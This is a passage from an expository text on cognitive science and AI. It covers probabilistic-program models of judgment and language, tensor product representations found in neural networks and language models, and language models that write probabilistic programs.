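A simplified version shows where such numbers come from. Suppose each player has a strength of 12 or 8, with equal probability. In any given match, a player has a 0.1 probability of being lazy, and a lazy player plays at half strength, which is 6 or 4. The player with the higher value wins, and a coin flip settles ties.

Two players of equal strength each win half the time. A strong player loses to a weak one only when the strong one is lazy and the weak one tries (6 against 8), which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the strong player wins with probability 0.91. Suppose we run the program 20,000 times and keep only the runs that fit the evidence. The table gives the expected number of runs.

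| | All runs | A beat B | A beat B, B beat C | A beat B, B was lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, B strong | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,763 | 475 |
| A strong, B weak | 5,000 | 4,550 | 1,342 | 500 |
| A weak, B strong | 5,000 | 450 | 317 | 450 |
| A weak, B weak | 5,000 | 2,500 | 738 | 475 |
| Share in which A is strong | 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.746 | 0.513 |

When A beats B, the probability that A is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.705, and the probability that B is strong falls to 0.295. If B then beats C, B has one win and one loss, and the probability that B is strong returns to 0.5. A has therefore beaten a better player than it first seemed, so the probability that A is strong rises to 0.746 even though A hasn't played again.

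The last column covers the case in which B is known to have been lazy against A. B played at 6 or 4, and even a weak player who tries can beat that, so the win is little evidence that A is strong, and the probability that A is strong is 0.513. Adding B's win over C leaves it at 0.513, because it no longer matters much how good B normally is. Statisticians call this pattern *explaining away*. Before the match, A's strength and B's laziness are independent. Once A has won, they are competing explanations of the result, so evidence for one makes the other less likely.

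### How people judged the players

Gerstenberg and Goodman (2012), in *Ping Pong in Church*, tested the full model on 30 people whom they recruited online. Each person saw 20 tournaments of three matches, 8 with single players and 12 with teams of two, and rated player A on a scale from −50 (very weak) to 50 (very strong). The single-player tournaments followed four patterns, each of which also appeared with all the results reversed:

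| Pattern | Results | Extra information in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | A beat B three times | B was lazy in match 2 |
| Strong indirect | A beat B, then B beat C and D | B was lazy in match 1 |
| Weak indirect | A beat B, then B lost to C and D | B was lazy in match 1 |
| Diverse | A beat B, C and D | C was lazy in match 2 |

People rated A highest after wins over three different opponents and lowest when B went on to lose to everyone else. In the team tournaments, they rated A highest after A had won with each of the other three players as a partner. Across all 20 tournaments, average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at r = 0.98. Averages can follow a pattern that no individual follows, so Gerstenberg and Goodman also compared the model with each person's ratings and found a median correlation of 0.92.

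One prediction failed. The model predicted a slightly higher rating for A after the strong indirect evidence than after three wins over the same opponent. People rated the two cases about the same, at 26.2 and 27.8, and only 16 of the 30 participants leaned in the predicted direction. Gerstenberg and Goodman point out that a higher chance of laziness in the model would remove the predicted difference, because A's single win would be more likely to be a fluke, while B would still be unlikely to be lazy three times in a row. That explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

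The second experiment, with 20 people, added a truthful commentator. People rated A from the results alone, then learned that a certain player had been lazy in a certain match, and rated A again. The model's definitions didn't need to change, because laziness was already one of its concepts and the new information could be added directly to the condition. Ratings of A fell considerably in the strong indirect pattern and barely changed in the confounded one, as the model predicted. They didn't fall when the lazy player had no connection with A, so people weren't simply moving toward the middle of the scale. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings and a median correlation of 0.86 with individuals' ratings.

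These fits are very close for a model with four short definitions. They are better evidence about how people combine assumptions with results than about where the assumptions come from, because participants were told that strength was fixed and that everyone had a 10% chance of underperforming. Participants do seem to have assumed on their own that partners' strengths add up. In their later chapter, Goodman and colleagues report that the model's predictions and people's judgments begin to diverge on some other questions. Critics also object that a theorist can tailor a program to a single task.

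### What would have happened, and what someone else was thinking

Programs can describe moving objects as well as tournaments. The functions then compute how balls roll and collide under roughly Newtonian laws, with a little random noise after each collision. Running the program forward predicts where a ball will go, and a query infers where it came from.

The program can also be used to judge whether one event caused another. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. The model first uses what happened to estimate anything unobserved. Then it removes A from the scene just before the collision and reruns the rest several times, because noise can change the outcome. The more often B misses the gate without A, the more A counts as the cause.

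In two video clips, ball A hits ball B and B goes through a gate. The balls move identically in both clips, and only the position of a brick differs. In the first clip, B would have bounced off the brick if A hadn't hit it. In the second, the brick is slightly to the side, and B would have gone through the gate anyway. People are much more willing to say that A caused B to go through in the first case than in the second. A theory based only on the actual movements has to treat both clips alike. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) also reports that the simulation model fitted people's judgments better than a rival built from features of what actually happened.

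On this account, the concept CAUSE is a procedure that works on any program of the right kind, not only programs about balls. According to Gerstenberg's *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (2024), the procedure needs a model of how things come about, a way to change something in that model, and a way to simulate the consequences. He extends the approach to cases where something happened because somebody failed to act, and to judgments about people. Given a program for how people make up their minds, the same procedure could be used to judge whether an argument persuaded someone to try harder.

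A program for how people make up their minds needs a query inside a query. In the table-tennis model, laziness was a coin flip, but a player may hold back because the opponent is weak. To model this, Goodman and colleagues replace the flip with a small query of the player's own:

```
(query
  (define slack (flip 0.3))
  slack
  (my-team-wins slack))
```

The player conditions on a future event, the team winning, and asks which action probably goes with it. The 0.3 represents the player's general preference for an easy match.

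Suppose the player has a strength of 12 and the opponent a strength of 5. The player wins even at half strength, so conditioning on a win leaves the probability of slacking at 0.3. Against an opponent with a strength of 8, a slacking player wins only if the opponent is also lazy. If the opponent is lazy with probability 0.1, the player's probability of slacking falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.7), or about 0.04. Now suppose a spectator sees the player slack but doesn't know which of these opponents the player faces, and thinks the two equally likely. The spectator can put the player's query inside another query to infer the opponent's strength. The probability that the opponent is the weaker one is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.04), or about 0.88. Because this inference relies on the player's reasoning, the spectator can make it before the opponent has hit a ball.

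The same arrangement can infer goals. The program represents a goal as a test that a state of the world can pass or fail. An inner query chooses actions likely to produce a state that passes, and an outer query infers which goal would explain the action someone took. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much of psychology, including emotions and moral judgments.

### From words to conditions

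These concepts still need a connection to language. Goodman and Lassiter (2014), in *Probabilistic Semantics and Pragmatics*, provide one by giving each word an expression in the same programming language that encodes knowledge of the world. Their example is the tug-of-war version of the game:

| Word | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Bob | the symbol `'Bob` |
| player | a test of whether something is on the list of players |
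| won | a test of whether something is the winner of a given match |
| strong | a function from a person to that person's strength |
| -est | a test of whether something has the highest value in its group |
| every | a comparison of sizes: there are as many players as players who won |

The program interprets a sentence by splitting it at a random point, splitting the pieces again until it reaches single words, and applying the parts to each other. Many of these attempts make no sense, such as those that use Bob as a function. They return an error instead of true, so the query discards them, along with the worlds that don't fit the sentence.

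The remaining expression is true or false in each imagined world, so it can be the condition of a query. To estimate Jane's strength, a listener queries `(strength 'Jane)` and adds a condition for each sentence. The estimate rises after the listener hears that Jane is on Team 1, Bob is on Team 2, and Team 1 beat Team 2. It falls again after "Bob is the weakest player", though that sentence doesn't mention Jane.

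In Goodman and Lassiter's account, a sentence restricts which worlds are possible, and knowledge of the world determines how likely each one is. Giving each sentence its own probability and multiplying them would be simpler, but it is right only if the sentences are unrelated. If "Jack is strong" has a probability of 0.2 and "Bob is strong" has a probability of 0.3, multiplying gives their conjunction a probability of 0.06. But if Jack is strong, men in this population may be strong in general, which makes Bob more likely to be strong as well.

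Background knowledge can also settle what an ambiguous sentence means. "Most players played in some match" could mean that most players took part in at least one match, or that a single match included most of the players. With ten matches, the first reading is true in many more imagined worlds than the second, which needs large teams. A listener who samples worlds and readings together will therefore favor the first. With only one match, both readings need large teams, so the listener has no reason to prefer either.

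### How strong is "strong"?

"Strongest" fits this scheme easily, but "Bob is strong" doesn't, because the function for "strong" returns a number and a condition has to be true or false. Goodman and Lassiter add a threshold θ, so that Bob is strong if his strength is at least θ. Nobody knows θ, so the listener has to infer it together with Bob's strength.

The listener learns too little about Bob if it simply keeps every combination of strength and θ that makes the sentence true. Suppose Bob's strength is low, middle or high with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and θ is equally likely to be at any of these levels. Low thresholds then become the most probable, because almost any strength satisfies them, and the probability that Bob's strength is high rises only from 0.25 to 0.375. In Goodman and Lassiter's simulation, which used a continuous scale, the listener learned almost nothing about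 Bob.

They solve this by making the listener think about why the speaker bothered to speak. The speaker in their model prefers sentences that would lead a literal-minded listener to the truth:

$$P(u\mid s,\theta)\;\propto\;P(u)\;L(s\mid u,\theta)^{5}$$

Here u is what the speaker says, s is Bob's strength, and L is the probability a literal listener would give to s after hearing u. P(u) favors silence over speaking by a factor of about 400 in the paper's settings. Suppose that, in the three-level example, the speaker can either call Bob strong or say nothing. If Bob's strength is high but the threshold is low, "strong" is true but uninformative, and the speaker says it with a probability of about 0.002. This rises to 0.01 with a middle threshold and 0.72 with a high one. A listener who knows this concludes that the threshold is probably high, and that Bob's strength is high with probability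 0.96.

On the continuous scale, "Bob is strong" moves the estimate of Bob's strength to about one standard deviation above average, though the exact result depends on settings such as the cost the model assigns to speaking. Because the threshold for "strong" adjusts to what is normal for the group, the word can describe a boy, a football player and a wall of very different strengths without needing a separate meaning for each.

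The uncertain threshold also gives the word vague boundaries. Someone is a borderline case if the threshold might fall near their level of strength. Lassiter and Goodman (2017), in *Adjectival vagueness in a bayesian model of interpretation*, apply this to the sorites paradox. Anyone very slightly weaker than a strong person seems to be strong too, but enough such steps would make everybody strong. On their account, each step is very probably fine because the threshold is unlikely to fall in so small a gap, but the chance of crossing it adds up over many steps.

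The general model of speakers and listeners has done well in experiments. In one, people had to pick out an object with a single word such as "blue" or "square", and the model's predictions correlated with their choices at about 0.99. The analysis of "strong" in Goodman and Lassiter's chapter, however, is a simulation, supported there by its match with familiar facts about how the word behaves. They also leave open which uncertainties a listener resolves by asking what is true and which by asking why the speaker said it. The choice was decisive for "strong", and they expect that researchers will have to settle it by experiment for each kind of word.

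## Vectors that can hold symbolic structure

To judge a tug-of-war player's strength, a listener has to remember who beat whom. A program can easily keep track of this because each name has its own place in an expression. A word vector has no such places, and averaging the vectors of the words in a sentence discards their order. Piantadosi and colleagues still argue that concepts are vectors, and that vectors can also store structured thoughts and run procedures, which are usually considered strengths of symbols.

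They aim to show that a single kind of representation can do what each of the rival theories requires, not to get rid of the symbolic theories. Their claim is at Marr's algorithmic level, so it concerns the representations and steps people use. The vectors could correspond to neural activity, though not necessarily directly.

### One format for the older theories

Prototype theory is the easiest to accommodate, because distance in a vector space can measure typicality. Storing several points for a category instead of one gives exemplar theory.

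Relations are harder to represent because the same item can play different roles. Lightning can be the cause in one event and the effect in another, so a vector for the thought that lightning caused a fire has to tie each item to its role, which researchers call *binding*. Piantadosi and colleagues also point to analogies, which vector arithmetic can sometimes solve. In word2vec, for instance, adding the vectors for "apple" and "cars" and subtracting the vector for "car" gives a result close to "apples". They admit that other researchers have found flaws in this method, and that a different way of comparing vectors fits people's analogies better.

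The theory theory requires concepts to be connected in a network. For example, whether a crowd is a parade depends on how many people there are, why they came and how they are walking. A child's theory of magnets might contain a law that two positive poles do not attract. To represent such connections and laws, Piantadosi and colleagues rely on systems that encode graphs and logical laws in vectors. They treat knowledge of procedures, such as how to count or do algebra, in a similar way, since neural networks can learn programs and store them in their activity or connection weights.

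They reverse the classical theory that a concept is a definition, proposing instead that the concept is a vector from which a person can produce a definition. A dictionary may define ravioli as small cases of pasta with a filling, but if concepts are not made of language, it is puzzling how that phrase could be the concept. Language models map words, phrases and whole sentences into one space, and researchers have built systems that turn a word's vector into a definition and a definition into a vector. A category invented on the spot, such as "things to give someone who has just published a book", also gets a vector, which can then be used in the same way as the vector of a single word. The evidence for this last case is thin, consisting of an informal trial in which a language model suggested a personalized pen, cover artwork and literary jewelry.

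These cases show that for each older theory, some vector model does roughly what the theory requires, but the model is different in each case. Text-trained vectors supply the similarities, hand-designed systems supply most of the binding, and language models supply the definitions.

### Fractions made of whole numbers

The idea that a vector could run a procedure sounds odd at first, and Piantadosi and colleagues explain it with a technique from logic. *Church encoding*, named after the logician Alonzo Church, uses the operations of one system to reproduce the behavior of another. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, but a programmer can store a/b as a pair of whole numbers, (a, b), and write rules for combining pairs:

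$$(a,b)+(c,d)=(ad+cb,\;bd)\qquad (a,b)\times(c,d)=(ac,\;bd)$$

The rules use only whole-number addition and multiplication. Adding (1, 2) to (1, 3) gives (1×3 + 1×2, 2×3) = (5, 6), which matches 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

In the pair (1, 2), 1 is the numerator only because of how the rules use it. A programmer could instead put the denominator first and change the addition rule to (a, b) + (c, d) = (ac, ad + cb). The pair (2, 1), which means two under the original rules, would then mean a half. A half plus a third would be (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (6, 5), which again means five sixths.

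Philosophers call this kind of meaning *conceptual role*. A representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations and from how the system uses it, and it need not be linked to anything in the world. Much of what people know about postage stamps seems to be of this kind, since it connects stamps to letters, delivery and payment. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the view that language models have no meanings at all. They argue that the models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because relations between internal states define conceptual role.

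One worry is that someone who knew how "dog" relates to other words, but could not recognize a dog in the street, would be missing part of the concept. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that representations need some connection to the world, and think vectors can have it. They cite work in which GPT-3, a language model trained on text, judged the similarity of color words, and its judgments yielded the color wheel. Other models learn from pictures paired with captions and represent both in the same vector space.

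Church encoding shows that vectors with the right operations can run the tug-of-war program, but this is weak evidence that human concepts are vectors. Some extremely simple systems, such as a grid of cells that switch on and off by local rules, can simulate any computer program under a suitable encoding. The grid could therefore run the program too, and nobody thinks that concepts are grids of cells. Piantadosi and colleagues prefer vectors to other systems of equal power because vectors plausibly describe brain activity and represent similarity naturally.

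### Who chases whom

*Vector symbolic architectures* represent each symbol as a long vector, often a random one, and carry out symbolic operations by arithmetic on those vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly *orthogonal* (at right angles), so their cosine is close to 0 and they are easy to tell apart.

Suppose such a system has to store where American presidents were born. It can bind Washington to Virginia by multiplying their vectors entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. Dividing the product by Washington's vector gives Virginia back. Several facts fit into one vector if the system adds them up:

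$$y=(\text{Virginia}\odot\text{Washington})+(\text{Texas}\odot\text{Johnson})$$

Dividing y by Johnson's vector gives Texas plus a scrambled remainder that resembles no vector in the system's vocabulary. The system then looks for the known vector closest to the result. If the vectors have 10,000 entries, each randomly 1 or −1, the result has a cosine of about 0.71 with Texas and typically about ±0.01 with any other known vector. With 50 presidents in the sum, the cosine with the right state is still about 0.14.

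Multiplication ignores order, so cats ⊙ dogs is the same vector as dogs ⊙ cats. A designer can encode order by introducing vectors for roles, or by shuffling the entries of one vector in a fixed, reversible way before combining it with another. With addition, multiplication and shuffling, a vector can represent lists, trees and graphs.

Binding a cause to its arguments takes more than adding the items' bare vectors, although Piantadosi and colleagues remark at one point that it could be as simple as adding vectors. If the vector for cats is (1, 2) and the vector for dogs is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats.

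Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general solution, partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against neural networks. He divided a structure into *roles* and the *fillers* that occupy them, and gave both kinds of thing a vector. The *tensor product* of a filler and a role, written ⊗, is a table containing every entry of the filler multiplied by every entry of the role. Let the role of chaser be (1, 1) and the role of chased be (1, −1). For cats chasing dogs, the two bindings and their sum are

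$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{chaser}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{chased}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When the dogs chase the cats, the same procedure gives a different matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

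To find out who is chasing in the cats-chase-dogs matrix, one multiplies it by the vector for chaser and halves the result:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the vector for cats. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (6, 2), and half of that is (3, 1), the vector for dogs. We halve the result because each role vector's dot product with itself is 2. The vector for dogs does not affect the first answer because the two role vectors are orthogonal.

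Smolensky proved that retrieval can be exact even if the role vectors are not orthogonal, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Retrieval then requires multiplying by a specially computed vector instead of the role vector. If the role vectors are random and there are more of them than the space has dimensions, retrieval gets gradually less accurate as the structure grows, whereas a computer memory with a fixed number of slots runs out of space.

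Tensor products grow quickly. Binding a filler with 300 entries to a role with 100 produces 30,000 numbers, and putting one thought inside another, as in "Sue thinks that cats chase dogs", multiplies the size again. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by keeping less of the product. Entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, so cats ⊙ chaser is (1, 2). This loss makes retrieval noisy, so the system has to clean up the result each time.

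### Tensor products inside trained networks

Smolensky built these structures by hand. He wrote in 1990 that the learning methods of the time seemed too weak for networks to learn linguistic structure on their own, and that if networks ever did learn it, someone would still have to explain how they represented it. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) took up that task and found tensor products in small recurrent networks, but the sentence-processing networks then in use did not seem to learn robust representations of structure.

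McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, repeated the search on a much larger scale. Take a small network that reads a list of letters, compresses it into one vector E and writes the list backward from that vector. The researchers first guess what the roles are, for example each letter's position counted from both ends. They then train a very simple second model, which has one vector for each letter and one for each role, to come as close as possible to E:

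$$E\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

The matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the tensor product to fit the network's coordinates. Finally, the researchers replace E with the approximation. If the rest of the network still writes the list backward, the approximation must contain the information the network was using.

They did this for four kinds of network and three tasks: copying lists of up to six letters, reversing them, and taking letters alternately from the two ends. With positions counted from both ends, the networks gave the correct output from the substituted vectors more than 99% of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 97.3% of the time in the twelfth. Results were poor when all letters had the same role, which removes information about their order. A scheme that described each letter's role by its two neighbors also did worse, even though it had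 729 roles to adjust instead of 21, so a large number of adjustable values does not explain the success.

In seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and GPT-2, the researchers studied the vector of the period that ends a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet." Because the period comes after all the words, its vector can carry information about each of them. The researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the period's vector. On simple sentences like this one, the decoder made no mistakes with either the real vectors or the tensor products. On lists of three to five nouns, it did about equally well with both.

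Success with an added decoder does not prove that the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the model's own vectors for the whole problem in all 25 layers and let the model answer. With roles designed for each task, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

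They also edited the vectors. Since a tensor product is a sum, replacing one part takes only a subtraction and an addition. In the animal example, subtracting cats ⊗ chaser and adding dogs ⊗ chaser turns the matrix for "cats chase dogs" into the one for "dogs chase dogs". In GPT-OSS, the researchers could move "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and get the answer the model would have given for "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way worked 98% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90.3%.

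Such edits might only move a word from, say, fifth place to eighth, without changing its grammatical role. To check, the researchers paired edits that covered the same distance but changed different grammatical roles, then applied each edit to the other's sentence. In several cases the mismatched edit never worked. Its highest success rate was 61%, compared with 100% for the matching edit, so word order explains some of the results but not all.

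The networks might still store an unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for cats-as-chaser and another for cats-as-chased. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some combinations, such as the letter A in first place, out of the approximation's training. If the combinations had arbitrary vectors, the approximation could place the leftover letters only by chance, and with three of them it would be right one time in six. It did clearly better than chance for almost every network. The exceptions were one kind of small network on the alternating task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

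The networks were trained on all these combinations, so this tests how they arrange their vectors, and a network may still fail on new combinations. In word2vec, for example, the vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" may be neatly related, but word2vec would have had no sensible vector for "queen" if the word had never occurred in its training text.

### Where the approximation is weaker

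The approximation was less accurate for networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically, which does not require remembering the original order. With the best roles the researchers tried, one kind of network answered correctly from the substituted vectors only 87% of the time. For sentences with more complicated grammar, word order described the period vectors better than grammatical roles did. The decoder also reconstructed these sentences more reliably from the approximation than from the actual vectors (96% versus 71% in the middle layer of GPT-OSS). McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model's vectors have a tensor product structure, though an imperfect one.

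How imperfect the approximation is depends on the measure. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found that a tensor product could account for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of simple sentences in three models built to represent sentences, and over 60% in three ordinary language models. So an approximation can preserve what a language model does while missing a good deal of what is in its vectors. They also showed why vector arithmetic works for analogies between sentences. If two sentences differ only in the chaser, subtracting one vector from the other cancels all the other bindings, so the difference is the same whatever the rest of the sentence says.

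The method is limited because researchers have to propose the roles, and an approximation can succeed with more detailed roles than the network uses. All the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear transformation, so a good fit does not show which one a network uses. The tasks were also ones that a short symbolic program could do perfectly, unlike most uses of language.

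Definitions are a separate test, and the results so far are discouraging. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested whether a language model's vector for a mathematical structure is a weighted sum of the vectors for the concepts that define it. A monoid, for example, is a semigroup with an identity element, so the vector for MONOID might combine those for SEMIGROUP and IDENTITY. Across 14 structures, the best combination of the defining concepts accounted for about 20% of a structure's vector, compared with 12–17% for random concepts. Adding the same requirement to two different structures, such as the existence of inverses, also shifted their vectors in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.03 to 0.06. These tests looked only for weighted sums, so a model might combine the concepts in some other way, but they count against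 the idea that a definition can be recovered directly from the geometry of the vectors.

### Related and unrelated vectors

Piantadosi and colleagues concede that no existing model has the whole range of human conceptual abilities. They wrote in 2024 that the best language models still struggled with causal reasoning, combination and analogy, and sometimes failed a simple task but did well on a slight variant. They also grant that it is unclear what in the brain a vector's entries would correspond to, and that these models learn from far more data than people do.

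The most serious technical difficulty with their account, still unresolved, is that binding works best with unrelated vectors, while similarity requires related ones. In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) compared ten mathematical frameworks and reached a similar conclusion, that vector models support graded similarity but struggle with explicit composition.

Cats and dogs should have similar vectors, and the cosine of (1, 2) for cats and (3, 1) for dogs is 0.71. The obvious way to find the role of dogs in "cats chase dogs" is to multiply the matrix by the vector for dogs from the other side and divide by 10, the dot product of that vector with itself. The result is (1.5, −0.5), which is the vector for chased plus half the vector for chaser. The chaser term appears because the vectors for cats and dogs are similar. Smolensky's exact method removes this error, but the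 vector it needs depends on which other concepts are in the thought.

Giving cats and dogs unrelated vectors would solve this, but the matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then have a cosine of 0, as if the two thoughts had nothing in common. Critics have objected that tensor products give combined thoughts the wrong similarities.

Piantadosi and colleagues' proposed solution is part of a general account of how people use concepts, in which long-term memory holds one vector for each concept and each task applies its own transformation, or *projection*, to it. People use one projection to judge similarity, another to list features, and another to produce definitions or sentences. Learning adjusts the shared vectors until they work well for all the tasks, so what someone learns in one task can help in the others. With invented values for size and tameness, a dog might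 be (6, 9), a wolf (7, 1) and a cat (3, 9). Someone choosing a pet would use a projection that emphasizes tameness, which puts the dog close to the cat. Someone wondering which animal could kill a sheep would use one that emphasizes size, which puts the dog close to the wolf.

Binding could have its own projection too, one that pulls similar concepts apart. For the two animal vectors, the projection that turns (x, y) into (−0.2x + 0.6y, 0.4x − 0.2y) sends cats to (1, 0) and dogs to (0, 1), which are orthogonal, while the shared vectors stay as similar as before. But a linear projection can fully separate only as many concepts as the space has dimensions, and people have very many concepts, so a realistic projection would have to be nonlinear or separate them only approximately.

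Piantadosi and colleagues propose this as a research direction and list the conflict between similarity and orthogonality among their open questions. The work on language models gives some reason to think the conflict can be resolved. Those models learn their vectors from text instead of drawing them at random, and the vectors still support binding well enough for researchers to edit them. McCoy and colleagues did not test whether the same vectors also match people's judgments of similarity.

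## Language models that write probabilistic programs

Someone has to write the tug-of-war program and supply an expression for every word a speaker might use. Goodman and Lassiter's listener can interpret "won" but not "claimed victory". Language models can handle almost any wording, but a trivial change to a question can turn a good answer into a bad one. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) propose using a language model to translate English into expressions of a probabilistic program, then running the program to do the reasoning.

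They argue that people can reuse more of the work of understanding language than of reasoning about the world. The same correspondences between words and thoughts recur constantly, so a learner can store them and quickly translate a new sentence into a thought. Questions about the world are less repetitive, and answering a new one often takes reasoning beyond any stored pattern. Infants also reason about objects and other people before they can speak, which suggests that language builds on an ability they already have. On this view, vectors learned from text model people's knowledge of words, and probabilistic programs model their thinking.

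### One sentence, from English to a posterior

Suppose a friend describes a tug-of-war tournament and says, "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh!" The listener's program works like the table-tennis one, except that strengths have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and each player has their own probability of slacking, anywhere between 0 and 1.

The translator is Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on source code. Its input consists of the program, seven example translations and the new sentence. Codex continues the pattern with an expression of this form:

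```
(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))
```

The sentence contains neither "won" nor "against", but Codex picks the right function from the program and translates "could not" as a negation. The program simulates tournaments and discards those in which Lio and Alex win. With these definitions, the sentence is true in only about 14% of simulated tournaments, because two people usually outpull one. In those tournaments Josh's average strength is about 66.5, compared with 50 overall. The friend also says that Josh beat Lio and Alex one at a time. Given all three sentences, the program estimates that Josh is a little less than one standard deviation above average and that a newcomer called Gabe has a 23.9% chance of beating him.

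The translation loses some of the meaning. "Even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex cooperated well, but the program has no variable for cooperation. The translation can also settle questions that the program might have answered by inference. Codex turns "pretty strong" into a strength above 60, "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9 and "several" into at least three. Goodman and Lassiter's listener had to work out such a threshold by reasoning about the speaker, whereas Codex supplies a number in one step. Wong and colleagues regard such numbers as the stored results of earlier reasoning about speakers, so translation and inference are not sharply divided, and they leave open where one should stop and the other begin.

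Sentences can also add to a program. Codex first interpreted "uncle" in a program about families as any sibling of a parent, which included sisters and left out uncles by marriage. Given a definition in plain English, it can instead write a new function for the word. This also works for *pāan'i*, a Northern Paiute word for a father's sister, which probably wasn't in Codex's training data, since a web search for it returned nothing. Codex also rebuilt the whole tug-of-war program from a short explanation of the game, with only a program about diseases and coughs as a style example.

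These are demonstrations, and the 2023 paper doesn't compare them with people's judgments. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes the first experiment to make such a comparison. A language model translated descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into code for a physics simulation, which then predicted whether a bump to the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. The predictions matched people's judgments almost as well as those of earlier simulations built from pictures. But Tenenbaum concedes that in every area where such models predict people well, scientists wrote at least part of the program, which nobody does for a human mind.

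### Building a program for the occasion

The friend might add that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match. People can easily take this into account, but the tug-of-war program has no variable for injuries, and nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. Lew, Tessler and colleagues had already pointed out, in *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, that the amount of common-sense knowledge is a problem both for building reasoning systems and for theories of how people store what they know.

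Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people build a small program for each situation and reason inside it. Let A be the answer, τ the problem, K everything a person knows, K′ the part of it that bears on the problem, and M the small program. The proposal is then that

$$P(A\mid\tau,K)\;\approx\;P(A\mid\tau,K')\;\approx\;P(A\mid M)$$

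The first step ignores knowledge that seems irrelevant, and the second replaces the rest with a program. The program gives coherent answers about the variables it contains, but even careful inference can't recover something important that the program leaves out.

In their implementation, Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, does everything except the final inference. It first translates the sentences into code. Kay's injury becomes a condition containing a function called `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match`, which is not yet defined. The language model then writes down in English what else might matter, here that such injuries are rare, that they weaken an athlete in later matches, and that stronger athletes probably try harder. It also lists which variables depend on which. It does this eight times, scores the versions, and keeps the best one. Then it writes a program that defines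 all the missing functions. In the program for Kay, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match and afterwards pulls with 70% of normal strength. Rejection sampling then performs the inference, as it did in Church.

### Judging athletes in three sports

Wong and colleagues tested this on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gave the results of several matches and came with eight questions about how strong three of the athletes were, how hard they tried (or how well they shot) in a particular match, and who would win two new matches. People gave five answers to each question, so they could show how unsure they were.

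| Experiment | Background in the story | Stories | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full account of how strength and effort produce results | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Names the main factors but doesn't explain how they work | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in 2, plus a new fact that another participant made up | 9 | 20 |

In the third experiment, people had to invent new facts that would change their own predictions. For example, one athlete had just taken an energy drink, another had hardly slept, and another was new to canoe racing. A program written in advance could not have used these facts, so this experiment has no hand-written model for comparison.

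The synthesized programs matched people's average judgments about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They also matched the spread of people's answers about that well, as measured by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In the first experiment, the programs therefore did roughly what Gerstenberg and Goodman's had done, but a language model had written them from the story.

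The same language model also answered the questions without a program, either directly or after reasoning in words. Its answers were generally further from people's than the programs' answers were. The gap was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports work in much the same way. Wong and colleagues point out that the tug-of-war task appears in many publications that the language model could have learned from, while the canoe version was new. The two methods did about equally well for biathlon, and the gap was largest in the third experiment.

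Without a program, the language model tended to give surprising results too much weight. In one canoe story, athlete A usually beat athlete C but lost once. People judged C to be weaker than average, but the language model rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C would beat A next time. The synthesized program can attribute the upset to A's lack of effort, so one odd result changes its estimate much less.

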